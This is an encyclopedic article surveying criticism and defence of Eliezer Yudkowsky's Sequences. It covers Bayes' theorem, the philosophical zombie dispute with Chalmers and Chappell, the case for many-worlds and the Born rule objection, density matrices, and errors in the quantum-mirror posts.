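# Criticism and Defence of Yudkowsky's Sequences

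## What the Sequences are and what they claim

The Sequences are several hundred linked blog posts on reasoning, philosophy, physics and artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. He wrote most of them between 2006 and 2009, and they came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. Their common subject is how a person should form beliefs and change them in response to evidence. They became the founding text of the internet forum LessWrong and of the rationalist community, the people and organisations that grew up around the forum. (The name has no connection with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz.) Philosophers have objected to Yudkowsky's treatment of philosophy and of consciousness, scientists and statisticians to his claims about quantum mechanics and probability, and cultural critics to the community his readers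 formed.

### Publication and readership

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for about two years. In early 2009 he founded LessWrong and moved his posts there as its first content. He had grouped many of them by theme into sequences, each meant to be read in order, which gave the work its name. Scott Alexander, an essayist who later answered some of the critics, joined the forum soon afterwards.

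A newcomer to the original posts had no obvious place to start. Rob Bensinger, who edited the book and announced it in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), compared their structure to "a complicated, looping web". He arranged 333 posts into 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, and added five older essays from Yudkowsky's personal website and six introductions of his own. The book is about 600,000 words long, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Readers could pay what they liked for the ebook, including nothing, and the proceeds went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI research nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. LessWrong's wiki page on the book, *Rationality*, describes it as a long introduction to the ideas behind the forum, the institute and substantial parts of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

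Yudkowsky wrote for people who wanted to solve large and difficult problems, such as designing artificial intelligence. He assumed some ease with science and mathematics, but did not write for specialists in any one field. One reader of the announcement complained that technical terms such as "probability distribution" appeared without explanation, and that the many hostile examples drawn from religion would drive believers away. Bensinger accepted the point about jargon, but replied that the text relied so heavily on religion as its standard example of false doctrine that removing it would mean writing a new book.

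### Reported research and Yudkowsky's own conclusions

The posts contain two kinds of material, and a criticism of one may not apply to the other. Much of the text reports research that others had already published, above all on the psychology of cognitive bias. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, and most of the field descends from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The book opens with this subject. *Rationality Reading Group* (2015), written by LessWrong members who studied the book together, explains that the first sequence presents biases as obstacles to the search for truth. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, called Yudkowsky's summaries of this literature useful, but added that the material "isn't cutting edge" and that anyone could read Kahneman and Tversky directly.

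In other posts, Yudkowsky argues for his own conclusions on questions where specialists disagree. He held that consciousness is entirely physical, that one interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that the accepted rules of scientific method fall short of the best available standard of reasoning.

Both kinds can occur within a single series. The posts on quantum mechanics, which began on 9 April 2008, start with standard laboratory situations such as photons passing through half-silvered mirrors. According to Yudkowsky's own guide, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, they turn to the rival interpretations only once most of the mathematical background is in place. Later posts argue that time is not a basic feature of the universe, and Yudkowsky warns in the guide that the series has by then left established physics for speculation. He also admits that throughout the earlier, more standard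 posts he treated the quantum equations as describing something real, although he knew that not all physicists agree. He held back the opposing view until late in the series because he thought it a major source of confusion.

### Bayes' theorem

One piece of mathematics underlies the whole work. Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* (2003), one of the older essays in the book, gives it in this form:

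P(A|X) = P(X|A) × P(A) / [P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)]

Here A is the hypothesis and X is the observation. P(A), the prior, is the probability of A before the observation. P(X|A) is the probability of observing X if A is true, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of observing X if A is false. P(A|X), the posterior, is the probability of A after observing X.

Yudkowsky's main example is a screening test. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive. Only 80 of the roughly 1,030 positive results come from women with cancer, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having the disease.

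Most people guess far too high. In the studies that Yudkowsky cites, only about 15% of doctors gave the right answer, and most put the figure between 70% and 80%. They in effect confused the share of cancers that the test detects with the chance that a positive result means cancer, and ignored how rare the disease was. When the researchers restated the problem using counts of women instead of percentages, so that the later figures already reflected how many women had cancer, 46% of doctors solved it.

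The calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives about 8.3 to 99, which is again 7.8%. A second, independent test with 90% detection and 5% false positives has a likelihood ratio of 18. If it is also positive, the probability rises to about 60%.

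So far the essay is textbook probability and published psychology. Yudkowsky then drew a much larger conclusion, that the scientific method is a special case of Bayes' theorem. He tested this against the philosopher Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a theory but never confirm it. In Bayesian terms, a successful prediction does make a theory more probable, but only to a limited degree, because some unknown rival theory might predict the same result. A failed prediction can count far more heavily. If a theory gives an observation a 0.0001% chance and the alternatives give it 1%, the observation shifts the odds against the theory by a factor of 10,000. On this account, Popper was right about the power of refutation but wrong to deny that confirmation exists. The wider view that beliefs should be held as probabilities and revised by Bayes' theorem is called Bayesianism, and Yudkowsky's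 most disputed claims depend on it to differing degrees.

### The claim about academic philosophy

Yudkowsky complains that academic philosophers leave questions open when they could settle them. "Philosophy doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments," he wrote in 2008. He wanted answers definite enough to guide someone building an artificial mind, and he thought the professional literature contained very few. A favourite example was the philosophical zombie, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without conscious experience, which he thought philosophers should have stopped debating long before.

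Yudkowsky described his alternative in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), using free will as the test case. As he saw it, a philosopher collects arguments for and against free will, defends the stronger position in a journal and moves on. He thought even a proof that the question is meaningless would not be enough, because people would still feel that there was a question, and that feeling is a psychological fact that needs explaining. He asked for a step-by-step account of the mental process that produces it.

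Yudkowsky's model answer concerned the riddle of whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound. He described a simple neural network in which outer units stand for the observable facts and one central unit stands for the category "sound". Even when someone knows every observable fact, so that all the outer units have fixed values, the central unit can still be undecided. A mind built like this would go on sensing an open question when nothing remained to find out. He offered the network as a metaphor and granted that real brains are far more complex. He did not accept as an explanation a story in which early humans who believed in free will had more children, because it might suggest why the belief exists but leaves out how a brain produces it.

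Readers on LessWrong took the method to have worked. The forum's wiki page *Free Will* lists the problem as "fully and completely dissolved".

Yudkowsky also stated a milder version in *Where Philosophy Meets Science* (2008). He argued that the founders of quantum mechanics ran the right experiments but made philosophical mistakes in interpreting them, above all by giving the observer's knowledge a role in physics. Physicists, not professional philosophers, later corrected these mistakes. He concluded that philosophy is important but "only practiced effectively from within a science". He left professional philosophers the problems too confused for any existing science, and advised them to learn all the relevant science they could and run their own experiments. He thought good philosophy was possible, but objected that the field had not sorted it from the rest, so an outsider had to read everything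 to find it.

### The claim about many-worlds

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the wave function, the mathematical description of a physical system, never collapses to a single result, and every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Yudkowsky argued in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (2008) that many-worlds "wins outright given our current state of evidence" because the simplest equations that fit the evidence contain no collapse. He thought the debate should have ended fifty years earlier. He was not a physicist, which he presented as an advantage because no senior colleague could block his papers or career.

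Yudkowsky also allowed in the essay that the other worlds are less well established than the existence of trees, and that an undiscovered law might leave only one world. He granted too that nobody knew why the Born rule holds. Under this rule, the probability of a quantum outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, the number that the wave function assigns to it. Yet a few paragraphs later he called many-worlds an established fact, so the essay supports both a cautious version of the claim and a very confident one.

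### The claim that Bayes is stricter than science

Yudkowsky's claim about science grew out of his claim about physics. In *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* (2008) he explained that he had chosen quantum mechanics partly because it was an unusually clean case. Nobody disputes the experimental results, and in principle one could write each interpretation as a computer program and see which is shorter. He argued that physicists who reject many-worlds are following the rules of science correctly, because those rules require a new theory to make a successful new prediction before it is accepted, and many-worlds seems to make none. If probability theory nevertheless favours many-worlds now, then the rules of science and the rules of probability can lead to different conclusions. He capitalised "Science" in these posts and explained in *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008) that he meant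 the ideal form of science. He was therefore criticising the method as scientists teach it, not careless journals or academic politics.

*Science Isn't Strict Enough* (2008) contains the central argument, which starts from a theory that Yudkowsky had at eighteen and later considered stupid. He made sure it had testable consequences and he meant to test it, which was all that the ideal of science required. Under that ideal, a scientist may hold any belief that experiment has not ruled out, so long as he moves to test it and accepts the result. Yudkowsky therefore could not have learned from the ideal beforehand that he had chosen a bad theory to test.

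Yudkowsky held that probability theory allows no such freedom. He returned to the screening test, this time with a false positive rate of 10%, and calculated a 7.5% chance of cancer. In his view, a doctor who answers that the evidence is too weak to say anything, or who assumes the worst out of caution, has made a mistake, because the evidence supports only that number. Yudkowsky called this standard "a new Way, stricter than Science". He applied it even where nobody knows the prior, writing that the reasoner must then estimate the prior as well as possible rather than pick a convenient figure. On this view, a correct answer exists even when the calculation is too hard to carry out, though the reasoner does not know it.

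Yudkowsky then moved from strictness to speed. In *Faster Than Science* (2008) he asked how scientists come to think of the right hypothesis at all. Suppose the answer is one of about four billion possible equations, the number that 32 bits can specify. If all are equally likely at first, raising one to a probability of 10% takes evidence that multiplies its odds by more than 400 million. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes a factor of only 81. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed before the decisive experiment, and a scientist who proposes the correct equation must already have used that evidence, knowingly or not. For a time, the scientist has good reason to believe something the scientific community has not yet confirmed.

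Yudkowsky thought the scientific community used evidence inefficiently. Each time scientists change their minds for a bad reason, such as the comfort of agreeing with colleagues, it takes more evidence to move them back. An individual or small group that avoided such errors could in principle reach the right answer sooner.

Yudkowsky warned in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that Bayesian reasoning is "much harder to use" than the ordinary rules, because one slip in a long chain of inference can lead anywhere, whereas in science a later experiment will usually correct the error. He thought scientists should keep insisting on experiments, because that demand protects a community whose members cannot trust their own reasoning. In *The Dilemma* he pointed to Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a well-known theorem about Bayesian reasoners and also helped test whether the Torah contains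 hidden prophecies, which the project failed to confirm. Yudkowsky did not want even someone of Aumann's ability to think that a formal theory of induction could replace the experimental method. But he objected to people who held their private reasoning to no higher standard than the community's public one.

### The faults Yudkowsky named in 2015

In the preface to the 2015 book, Yudkowsky listed five large mistakes in the original posts. He thought the worst was teaching a theory of reasoning without seeing that the hard part was learning to practise it. The second was using grand, abstract problems as examples instead of everyday ones. The two were connected, since people find it harder to practise a skill on problems remote from their lives. He said that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training workshops, was trying to fix these problems. He also thought he had written too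 much about rational belief and too little about rational action, and had organised the material badly, which Bensinger's new arrangement partly corrected.

Yudkowsky's fifth mistake was rudeness. He had called ideas stupid when he thought they were, though by his own account only after discussing them. In 2009 he suspected that open contempt for something like homeopathy might be useful, because polite treatment lets people feel they can hold a belief without losing status. In 2015 he still saw some truth in this, but he had come to take more seriously the danger of building communities that greet unpopular outside views with "open mockery and contempt", a concern related to some critics' charge of cultishness. He thought his readers had behaved well on the whole and gave Alexander part of the credit.

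These faults all concern teaching, emphasis, arrangement or tone. In the preface, Yudkowsky did not withdraw any of his claims about academic philosophy, many-worlds or the limits of scientific method, and the essays on physics and science remained in the book as sequences S and T.

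## Philosophers on originality and consciousness

### The charge of reinvention

Luke Muehlhauser, who had blogged about philosophy for years before he found LessWrong, told the forum's readers in March 2011 that their usual positions had been standard in Quinean naturalism for half a century. This academic movement is named after the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that philosophy is continuous with science.

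Muehlhauser compared Quine and Yudkowsky point by point. Both thought that philosophy cut off from science was bad philosophy. Quine was an empiricist and a reductionist, and he rejected libertarian free will, the idea that choices escape ordinary causation. He dismissed endless arguments over the meaning of vague words such as "knowledge", and denied that philosophers have any special source of insight. He preferred to dissolve or restate the traditional big questions, as Yudkowsky did with free will. He proposed studying how people form beliefs instead of building a separate theory of knowledge, asking "Why not settle for psychology?" By Muehlhauser's account, the two men also gave the same answer to the objection that using science to justify science is circular. They answered that people can examine their own minds only with the minds they have, but can still find faults that way.

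Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central collection of this kind of philosophy. Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers did such work and named several, including Hilary Kornblith, Stephen Stich and the Churchlands. He granted that they were a minority and that most of their colleagues still tested definitions against intuition, as Socrates had. So Yudkowsky's complaint about the profession as a whole could still be fair, but he was wrong to suppose that hardly anyone in it did what he asked.

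Yudkowsky called his position on free will, for example, "Requiredism", because he thought that choice and responsibility require some determinism and are not merely compatible with it. Critics who had studied philosophy recognised the position as compatibilism, the long-established view that free will is consistent with determinism. Muehlhauser agreed in 2012 that the conclusion was standard compatibilism, but noted that Yudkowsky also drew on work that philosophers seldom apply to the subject, such as Judea Pearl's mathematics of causality.

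That remark came in a longer survey of the Sequences, in which Muehlhauser pointed to textbooks that cover most of the material on evolution and much of the material on quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky objected strongly, saying that he had credited the science he reported and that Muehlhauser vastly overstated how much of the rest resembled earlier work. He argued that philosophy is varied enough to contain a rough precedent for almost anything. He thought most of the substance lay in the motivations, the arguments, the exact form of the conclusions and what a writer does with them. For example, saying in general that intuitions arise in the brain does not explain how a brain produces the puzzle of free will.

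This is a good answer to a charge of copying, but Muehlhauser had not accused Yudkowsky of that. Muehlhauser added a line to his survey saying that most of the content was probably original. He still thought readers overrated its novelty, and mentioned one who had wrongly credited Yudkowsky with originating two ideas.

Failing to cite earlier work and not knowing about it are different faults, and neither makes Yudkowsky's compatibilism false. Missing citations mainly hurt readers. Someone who learns compatibilism under the name Requiredism cannot easily look up the objections to it, and one commenter complained that Yudkowsky's opponents had to redo existing philosophical work before they could criticise him. Muehlhauser wrote in *Philosophy* that Yudkowsky had made most of his philosophical progress alone, while working on AI, and only later looked for the nearest standard position. On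 this account, he did not plagiarise, but he also did not know the literature.

Working alone had another drawback. A professional philosopher commenting under *Philosophy* as "djc", whom readers identified as David Chalmers, wanted his profession to benefit from good ideas on LessWrong. He had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, to five leading decision theorists. Those who replied had not grasped its main idea, and he concluded that the paper was not clear enough. He wrote elsewhere that isolation usually leads to mistakes and reinventions, but also to new ideas.

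### Chalmers's zombie argument

Chalmers is also the philosopher Yudkowsky attacked at greatest length, over the philosophical zombie. In the version given by Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Zombies are conceivable. People can imagine them coherently, and no contradiction appears even on reflection.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible. They could have existed, perhaps in a very different sort of universe.
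3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical, because a universe could match ours in every physical respect and still lack it.
4. Consciousness is therefore not physical, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

Chalmers also states the argument more generally. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe and Q any truth about conscious experience, such as that someone is in pain. Physicalism requires that P guarantee Q, so if P could hold without Q, physicalism is false. Chalmers does not think that zombies exist, and he doubts that they could exist under our laws of nature.

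Physicalists usually reject one of the first two premises. Some hold that zombies are not really conceivable, because explaining everything a brain does would leave nothing about consciousness to explain. Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare consciousness to water, which people could once imagine without H2O even though water is H2O and could not have been anything else.

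### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky wrote *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) partly to answer the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had accused him of not engaging with the complex arguments of real philosophers. Yudkowsky first argued that failing to notice a contradiction is weak evidence that none exists, since contradictions can be very hard to find even in simple systems of logic. Chappell replied that philosophers would call an idea with no noticed contradiction merely "apparently" conceivable. The first premise of the zombie argument, that zombies are conceivable, requires more than that, so Yudkowsky's point is a reason to doubt the premise but does not show that it is false.

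His main objection is about what causes people to talk about consciousness. A zombie is physically identical to a person, so its brain and fingers do exactly what the person's do. A zombie Chalmers would write the same books about the mystery of consciousness. Every cause found by tracing the real Chalmers's keystrokes back through his nerves to his brain would also be present in the zombie. If that is right, consciousness plays no part in explaining why anyone talks about consciousness.

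Yudkowsky thought this absurd. People notice their own awareness and then say that they are aware, so awareness seems to be one of the causes of what they say. Anyone who denies this must accept a non-physical consciousness, a separate physical reason why people talk about it, and a law that happens to make the talk true. Yudkowsky argued that so many unexplained assumptions make the theory improbable. He preferred two simpler theories. The first is that consciousness is something physical that science does not yet understand. The second, which he did not endorse but found easier to understand, is that consciousness is a non-physical substance that acts on the body, as Descartes believed.

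Chalmers had already discussed the problem in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he described his zombie twin writing chapter after chapter about consciousness. He concluded that whatever explains the twin's claims also explains his own, so the explanation does not depend on consciousness. He called the situation "at once delightful and disturbing", but did not think it obviously fatal. Yudkowsky quoted these passages and acknowledged that Chalmers had set out the difficulty in detail. Yudkowsky had evidently relied at least partly on the book's free online preview.

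Much later, Scott Alexander repeated some of these points in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (2025), which argued that beings without qualia, the felt qualities of experience, would still report having them. He later noted that a correspondent had found a very similar argument in David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, starting on page 289. *David Chalmers*, a page in an unofficial index to Alexander's blog, reproduces the note.

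Yudkowsky did add a reply to Chalmers's defence. Chalmers held that having an experience justifies a belief about it, whether or not the experience caused the belief. The zombie has no experience, so it lacks that justification. Yudkowsky pointed out that Chalmers's hand wrote that defence too, and that the zombie's hand would have written the same words. On Chalmers's account, the physical process that produces his books would still produce the claim that consciousness exists if consciousness did not exist.

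Chappell answered in the comments, and Yudkowsky responded in *Zombie Responses* (2008). They disagreed on three main points:

- **The law connecting mind and matter.** Chappell saw nothing miraculous in a law that keeps experience in step with the brain, since the constants of physics are also brute facts. Yudkowsky admitted that "miraculous" was a poor word, but said that the law was still an extra, improbable assumption.
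- **The zombie's words.** Chappell held that a zombie's sentences mean nothing, so the zombie cannot be mistaken. Yudkowsky replied that an unconscious machine could draw a map of Texas and another could check it against the roads. He thought accuracy of that kind needed no consciousness.
- **Knowledge.** Chappell said that Yudkowsky had assumed that a belief counts as knowledge only if the fact helped to cause it. Yudkowsky's answer was that a mind checking its own reasoning should distrust any step that would produce the same belief if the belief were false.

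The third disagreement matters most because Yudkowsky's objection is very strong if knowledge requires a causal link, but much weaker if people can know their own experiences simply by having them. Neither man showed that the other's view of knowledge was wrong.

Chappell also complained that Yudkowsky had found nothing contradictory in the zombie world, only something strange. Yudkowsky replied that the zombie world, as he defined it, contains every cause of everything anyone can observe, including whatever makes a person say "I think therefore I am". If "consciousness" is the name of that cause, he argued, the zombie world contains consciousness, which contradicts its description. He granted that this argument depends on an empirical claim, that inward awareness causes the words, and concluded only that zombies were very probably impossible.

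### The word "epiphenomenalism"

Chalmers also commented under *Zombies! Zombies?*, saying that Yudkowsky had argued against the wrong thesis. Yudkowsky had given epiphenomenalism as the "standard term" for the position of people who infer from the possibility of zombies that consciousness is non-physical. Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events cause conscious experience, which itself causes nothing physical. Chalmers accepted that zombies are possible, but he thought his argument left three options open, and he did not favour epiphenomenalism over the other two.

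One of the others is interactionism, which holds that consciousness is non-physical and does affect the body. Interactionists believe that some physical events lack a sufficient physical cause and that consciousness helps cause them. In *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, Chalmers (2004) explained how an interactionist can still accept that zombies are possible. In the zombie world, the same physical events happen, but either something else takes the causal role of consciousness, or nothing does and the events have no explanation.

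The third option is Russellian monism. Physics describes what mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. Russellian monists hold that this inner nature is conscious or gives rise to consciousness. Consciousness then has effects because it belongs to the things physics describes. A zombie world would have the same physical structure but a different inner nature.

Yudkowsky replied that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. He argued that if consciousness helps to move a person's lips, a world without it lacks one of the causes of speech, and its zombies would write papers on consciousness "for literally no reason". He thought anyone who imagined such a world had not imagined it fully. He found Russellian monism harder to assess and admitted that he was still confused about it.

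Yudkowsky and Chalmers defined the zombie world differently. Yudkowsky's has to contain all the causes of observable behaviour, and on that definition he is right that zombies require epiphenomenalism. Chalmers required only that the physical facts be the same. An interactionist can accept that such a world is possible, because interactionists hold that some causes of behaviour in the actual world are not physical.

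According to Chalmers, the philosopher John Perry had made the same inference before Yudkowsky, claiming that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. Chalmers's reply to Perry appeared four years before Yudkowsky's essay, and Chappell referred Yudkowsky to it in 2008. The sentence about the standard term nevertheless remained in the 2015 book.

The mistake is partly excusable, because the 1996 version of Chalmers's argument had a further premise, that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. That premise rules out interactionism and makes epiphenomenalism much harder to avoid. Chalmers wrote in 2002 that he had set interactionism aside partly because it seemed to conflict with physics, and that he now found this reason "much too glib". The wider set of options was in print by 2008, and *Chalmers on consciousness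 and its place in nature, contd* (2011), a set of undergraduate slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists all three.

### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The argument over the label returned in August 2023, when a philosophy undergraduate called Yudkowsky "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong" in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, with zombies as one of the main examples. The student said Yudkowsky had confused epiphenomenalism with the general view that consciousness is non-physical, and that no undergraduate would make such an error. Yudkowsky had cited the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* to show that he was not attacking a straw man, but the student quoted a passage from the same entry saying that people who accept zombies need not be epiphenomenalists. The introduction to the encyclopedia's *Zombies* (2003), as revised in 2015, likewise concludes only that "some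 kind of dualism is true" if zombies are possible.

Yudkowsky answered that he had defined zombies correctly, and quoted the encyclopedia's requirement that they be subject to causal closure. He said he had meant that philosophers were confused about what the thought experiment showed, not that they openly present zombies as proof of epiphenomenalism. The author replied that the definition was not in dispute. The author was right about this, because the 2008 sentence made a false claim about what philosophers call the position.

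A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken, but rejected the comparison with undergraduates because they had marked far worse work. The commenter called the error "quite subtle" and noted that many philosophers of mind think the possibility of zombies leads to epiphenomenalism, given plausible further assumptions. The author then admitted to exaggerating a little. Another commenter had recently asked Chalmers in person, and Chalmers confirmed that Yudkowsky had misdescribed his position. This commenter thought the essay should carry a correction, but added that some professional philosophers also argue that believers in zombies cannot really avoid epiphenomenalism.

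Yudkowsky's conclusion is much less unusual than his description of his opponents. In a comment on *Zombies Redacted* (2016), his shortened version of the essay, a reader posted survey figures for professional philosophers. About 16% thought zombies were inconceivable and 36% thought they were conceivable but not possible, so roughly half agreed with Yudkowsky that zombies could not exist. About 23% thought they were possible. Robert Kirk, who put forward an early version of the zombie argument in 1974, later wrote a book arguing that the idea is incoherent (Kirk 2005).

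### The causal objection under the right name

Once the label is corrected, the causal objection applies to fewer views, but it keeps its full force against epiphenomenalism, which must hold that people describe their experiences correctly even though the experiences never influence the descriptions. Chappell compared the law that matches experiences to descriptions with the constants of physics, which happen to permit life. One reader replied that the comparison fails. If many universes exist with different constants, living observers will always find themselves in one that permits life. But conscious beings could exist in a universe where their experiences did not match what they said, so the same reasoning cannot explain the match.

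Russellian monism only partly escapes this objection. When someone truthfully writes "my wristwatch is black", and not by luck, the watch is one of the causes of the sentence. The Russellian monist can say something similar about consciousness because, on this view, it belongs to the matter that moves the hand. But a person made of matter with the same structure and a different inner nature would write the same sentence about being conscious, and it would be false. The monist still has to explain why people in the actual world are right when they write that they are conscious.

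Interactionism avoids the objection, because on that view consciousness helps to cause what people say about it. But physics seems to leave no gap where consciousness could act. Chalmers suggested that quantum mechanics might provide one, if conscious observation makes the wave function collapse. He was not much inclined to endorse interactionism, but he thought physics had not ruled it out. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse, and so no gap of this kind. Yudkowsky's case against this form of interactionism therefore depends on whether he was right about quantum mechanics.

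## Scientists on quantum mechanics, probability and psychology

### The case for many-worlds

Yudkowsky's *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* starts from the fact that the same equations describe every small system physicists have tested. An unstable atom can enter a superposition, a combination of having decayed and not having decayed. If the equations also hold at larger scales, the superposition spreads to a detector beside the atom, to the cat in Schrödinger's thought experiment, which dies if the atom decays, and to the person who opens the box. One version of that person sees a dead cat and another sees a live one. The two versions differ in the positions of so many particles that they have practically no further effect on each other, so neither sees a mixture of the two outcomes.

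Yudkowsky measured a theory's simplicity by the length of the program needed to state it, so he counted added laws against a theory but not extra worlds. He considered collapse an added law because a program that applies the quantum equations everywhere already produces the other worlds, and a collapse theory needs more instructions to delete them.

He also argued from relativity. In his example, two people light-years apart each measure one of a pair of entangled photons, with their instruments set 20° apart. They get the same result about 12% of the time, although each result on its own is a 50/50 chance. Bell's theorem rules out the explanation that the photons carried fixed results from the start. Yudkowsky concluded that if each measurement has only one outcome, something must travel faster than light. In many-worlds, both outcomes occur in both places, and the correlation appears only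 when the two people meet. He acknowledged that this reasoning might contain a hidden assumption.

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter who had studied quantum mechanics, pointed out that the choice was wider than many-worlds or collapse. His example was the physicist John Cramer's transactional interpretation, which Yudkowsky had passed over quickly. In it there is one world, and causes run backward as well as forward in time. Porter did not favour this interpretation himself.

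### The Born rule

Porter mainly objected that many-worlds is a longer theory than it looks. The quantum equations alone give no probabilities, and physicists test the theory by its probabilities. To make predictions, a believer in many-worlds must add the Born rule, which Porter thought amounted to bringing back collapse as a method of calculation.

Suppose a measurement has two possible outcomes, with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. The Born rule gives them probabilities of 0.6² and 0.8², or 36% and 64%. But the simplest version of many-worlds has one branch for each outcome, so counting branches gives 50% each. After 100 such measurements, most branches would contain a nearly even split of results, whereas real experimenters would find about 36 of one and 64 of the other. Porter concluded that if branches count equally, experiment has already refuted many-worlds.

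Yudkowsky had admitted the puzzle in the same essay. He hoped for a solution that needed no new law, and mentioned Robin Hanson's idea that larger branches might disrupt very small ones and so change the count. He also noticed a problem with counting observers in general. If someone could arrange to be split into a trillion copies after winning a lottery and then merged again, counting copies would make winning almost certain. The Born rule does not allow this trick, which Yudkowsky found interesting, but he did not think this explained the rule.

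The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to derive the Born rule from the theory of rational choice, by asking how a person who expects to branch should bet. Yudkowsky was suspicious of this approach because he thought that even if he cared nothing for the worlds in which he lost a lottery, he would still mostly find himself in one of them.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing, gave a more mathematical answer in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, where he called the Born rule "pretty much the only possibility that makes mathematical sense". The quantum equations can turn a state with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 into one with amplitudes 1 and 0. The squares add up to 1 both before and after, as probabilities must, but the amplitudes add up to 1.4 before and 1 after. This is a good reason to use squares if there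 are probabilities at all, but it does not explain what a 36% chance means when both outcomes certainly happen.

Specialists still disagree about whether anyone can close that gap. Wallace's *The minimalism of many worlds* (2025) defends a picture with neither probability nor collapse at the fundamental level. Adlam and Barandes's *Against Many Worlds* (2026) surveys the possible ways of obtaining the Born rule and argues that, for structural reasons, none can succeed.

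Porter's objection weakens Yudkowsky's argument without reversing it, because collapse theories need the Born rule too. If both sides assume the rule, a theory with a physical collapse still has to describe an extra process. But a physicist on LessWrong pointed out that a program written only to predict experiments solves the quantum equation and applies the Born rule, whichever interpretation its author prefers. Many-worlds is no shorter than that program, so preferring many-worlds requires the further belief that the wave function is real.

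### Density matrices

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky had made this belief look easier than it is by saying too little about density matrices. A density matrix is a table of numbers that gives the probability of each outcome of any measurement on a system. Physicists use one when a single wave function cannot describe the system, for example when a machine prepares particles in different states at random.

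In a comment under one of Yudkowsky's posts, Aaronson asked how a reader would break this matrix down into definite quantum states:

((1/2, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2))

Let |0⟩ and |1⟩ be two basic states of a particle. The state |+⟩ combines them with equal amplitudes, and |−⟩ combines them with amplitudes of equal size and opposite sign. A machine that produces |+⟩ three-quarters of the time and |−⟩ one-quarter of the time gives Aaronson's matrix. So does a machine that produces |+⟩ half the time, |0⟩ a quarter of the time and |1⟩ a quarter of the time.

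No measurement on the particles can distinguish the machines. For example, a test for |+⟩ succeeds 75% of the time with the first machine. With the second, it always succeeds on the half of the particles that are |+⟩ and succeeds half the time on the rest, so it also succeeds 75% of the time overall.

A density matrix fits several lists of candidate wave functions, and nothing in it favours one list. This is awkward for anyone who says that each particle really has one wave function and that the matrix merely expresses ignorance of which. Another reader answered that two situations can differ in reality even if they lead to the same predictions. Aaronson replied with a version of the problem that goes back to Einstein. When two systems are entangled, an action on one can change which list is appropriate for the other, even if it is light-years away. If the list describes reality, that change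 has to travel faster than light.

Supporters of many-worlds, called Everettians after the physicist Hugh Everett, answer that only the universe as a whole has its own wave function. Suppose a particle is entangled with its environment, so that |+⟩ goes with one state of the environment, with amplitude √3/2, and |−⟩ goes with another, with amplitude 1/2. The squares of these amplitudes are 3/4 and 1/4, and anyone who examines only the particle gets exactly Aaronson's matrix. Everettians need not choose between the lists, because in their view the particle never had a separate wave function. *The quantum red pill*, an explanation of density matrices for readers with some mathematics, likewise presents them as the correct description of any part of a larger system. It adds that how branches separate in the real universe is still a hard question.

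The Everettian answer is consistent, so density matrices do not refute many-worlds. But it relies on the assumption that one wave function describes the whole universe, which opponents of many-worlds dispute. Yudkowsky's readers needed to know about this assumption to judge how strong his case was.

### Errors in the physics

A LessWrong member asked on Physics StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, what mistakes a reader might pick up from the quantum posts. Aaronson answered that he enjoyed the posts, approved of their aims, and thought they got most of the technical material right. He had reservations about their handling of density matrices and the strength of the case for many-worlds.

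The answers also identified a small error in Yudkowsky's treatment of a half-silvered mirror, which lets part of a light beam through and reflects the rest. He multiplied the reflected amplitude by the imaginary number i, but the factor for an ordinary mirror of this kind is −1. Some real beam splitters behave as he described, and the results of his basic experiment are the same either way.

A physicist with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry described a more serious error in Yudkowsky's rules for half-silvered mirrors in *a new intro to quantum physics with the math fixed*. Each mirror should also multiply both amplitudes by 1/√2, about 0.71, so that the probabilities still add up to 100%. Yudkowsky left this factor out and rescaled the totals at the end, which works for his main example but fails for simple variations. If a detector blocks one of two paths before the light reaches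 a second mirror, it should catch the photon 50% of the time, and the two detectors beyond the mirror should catch it 25% of the time each. Yudkowsky's rules give one-third for each of the three detectors.

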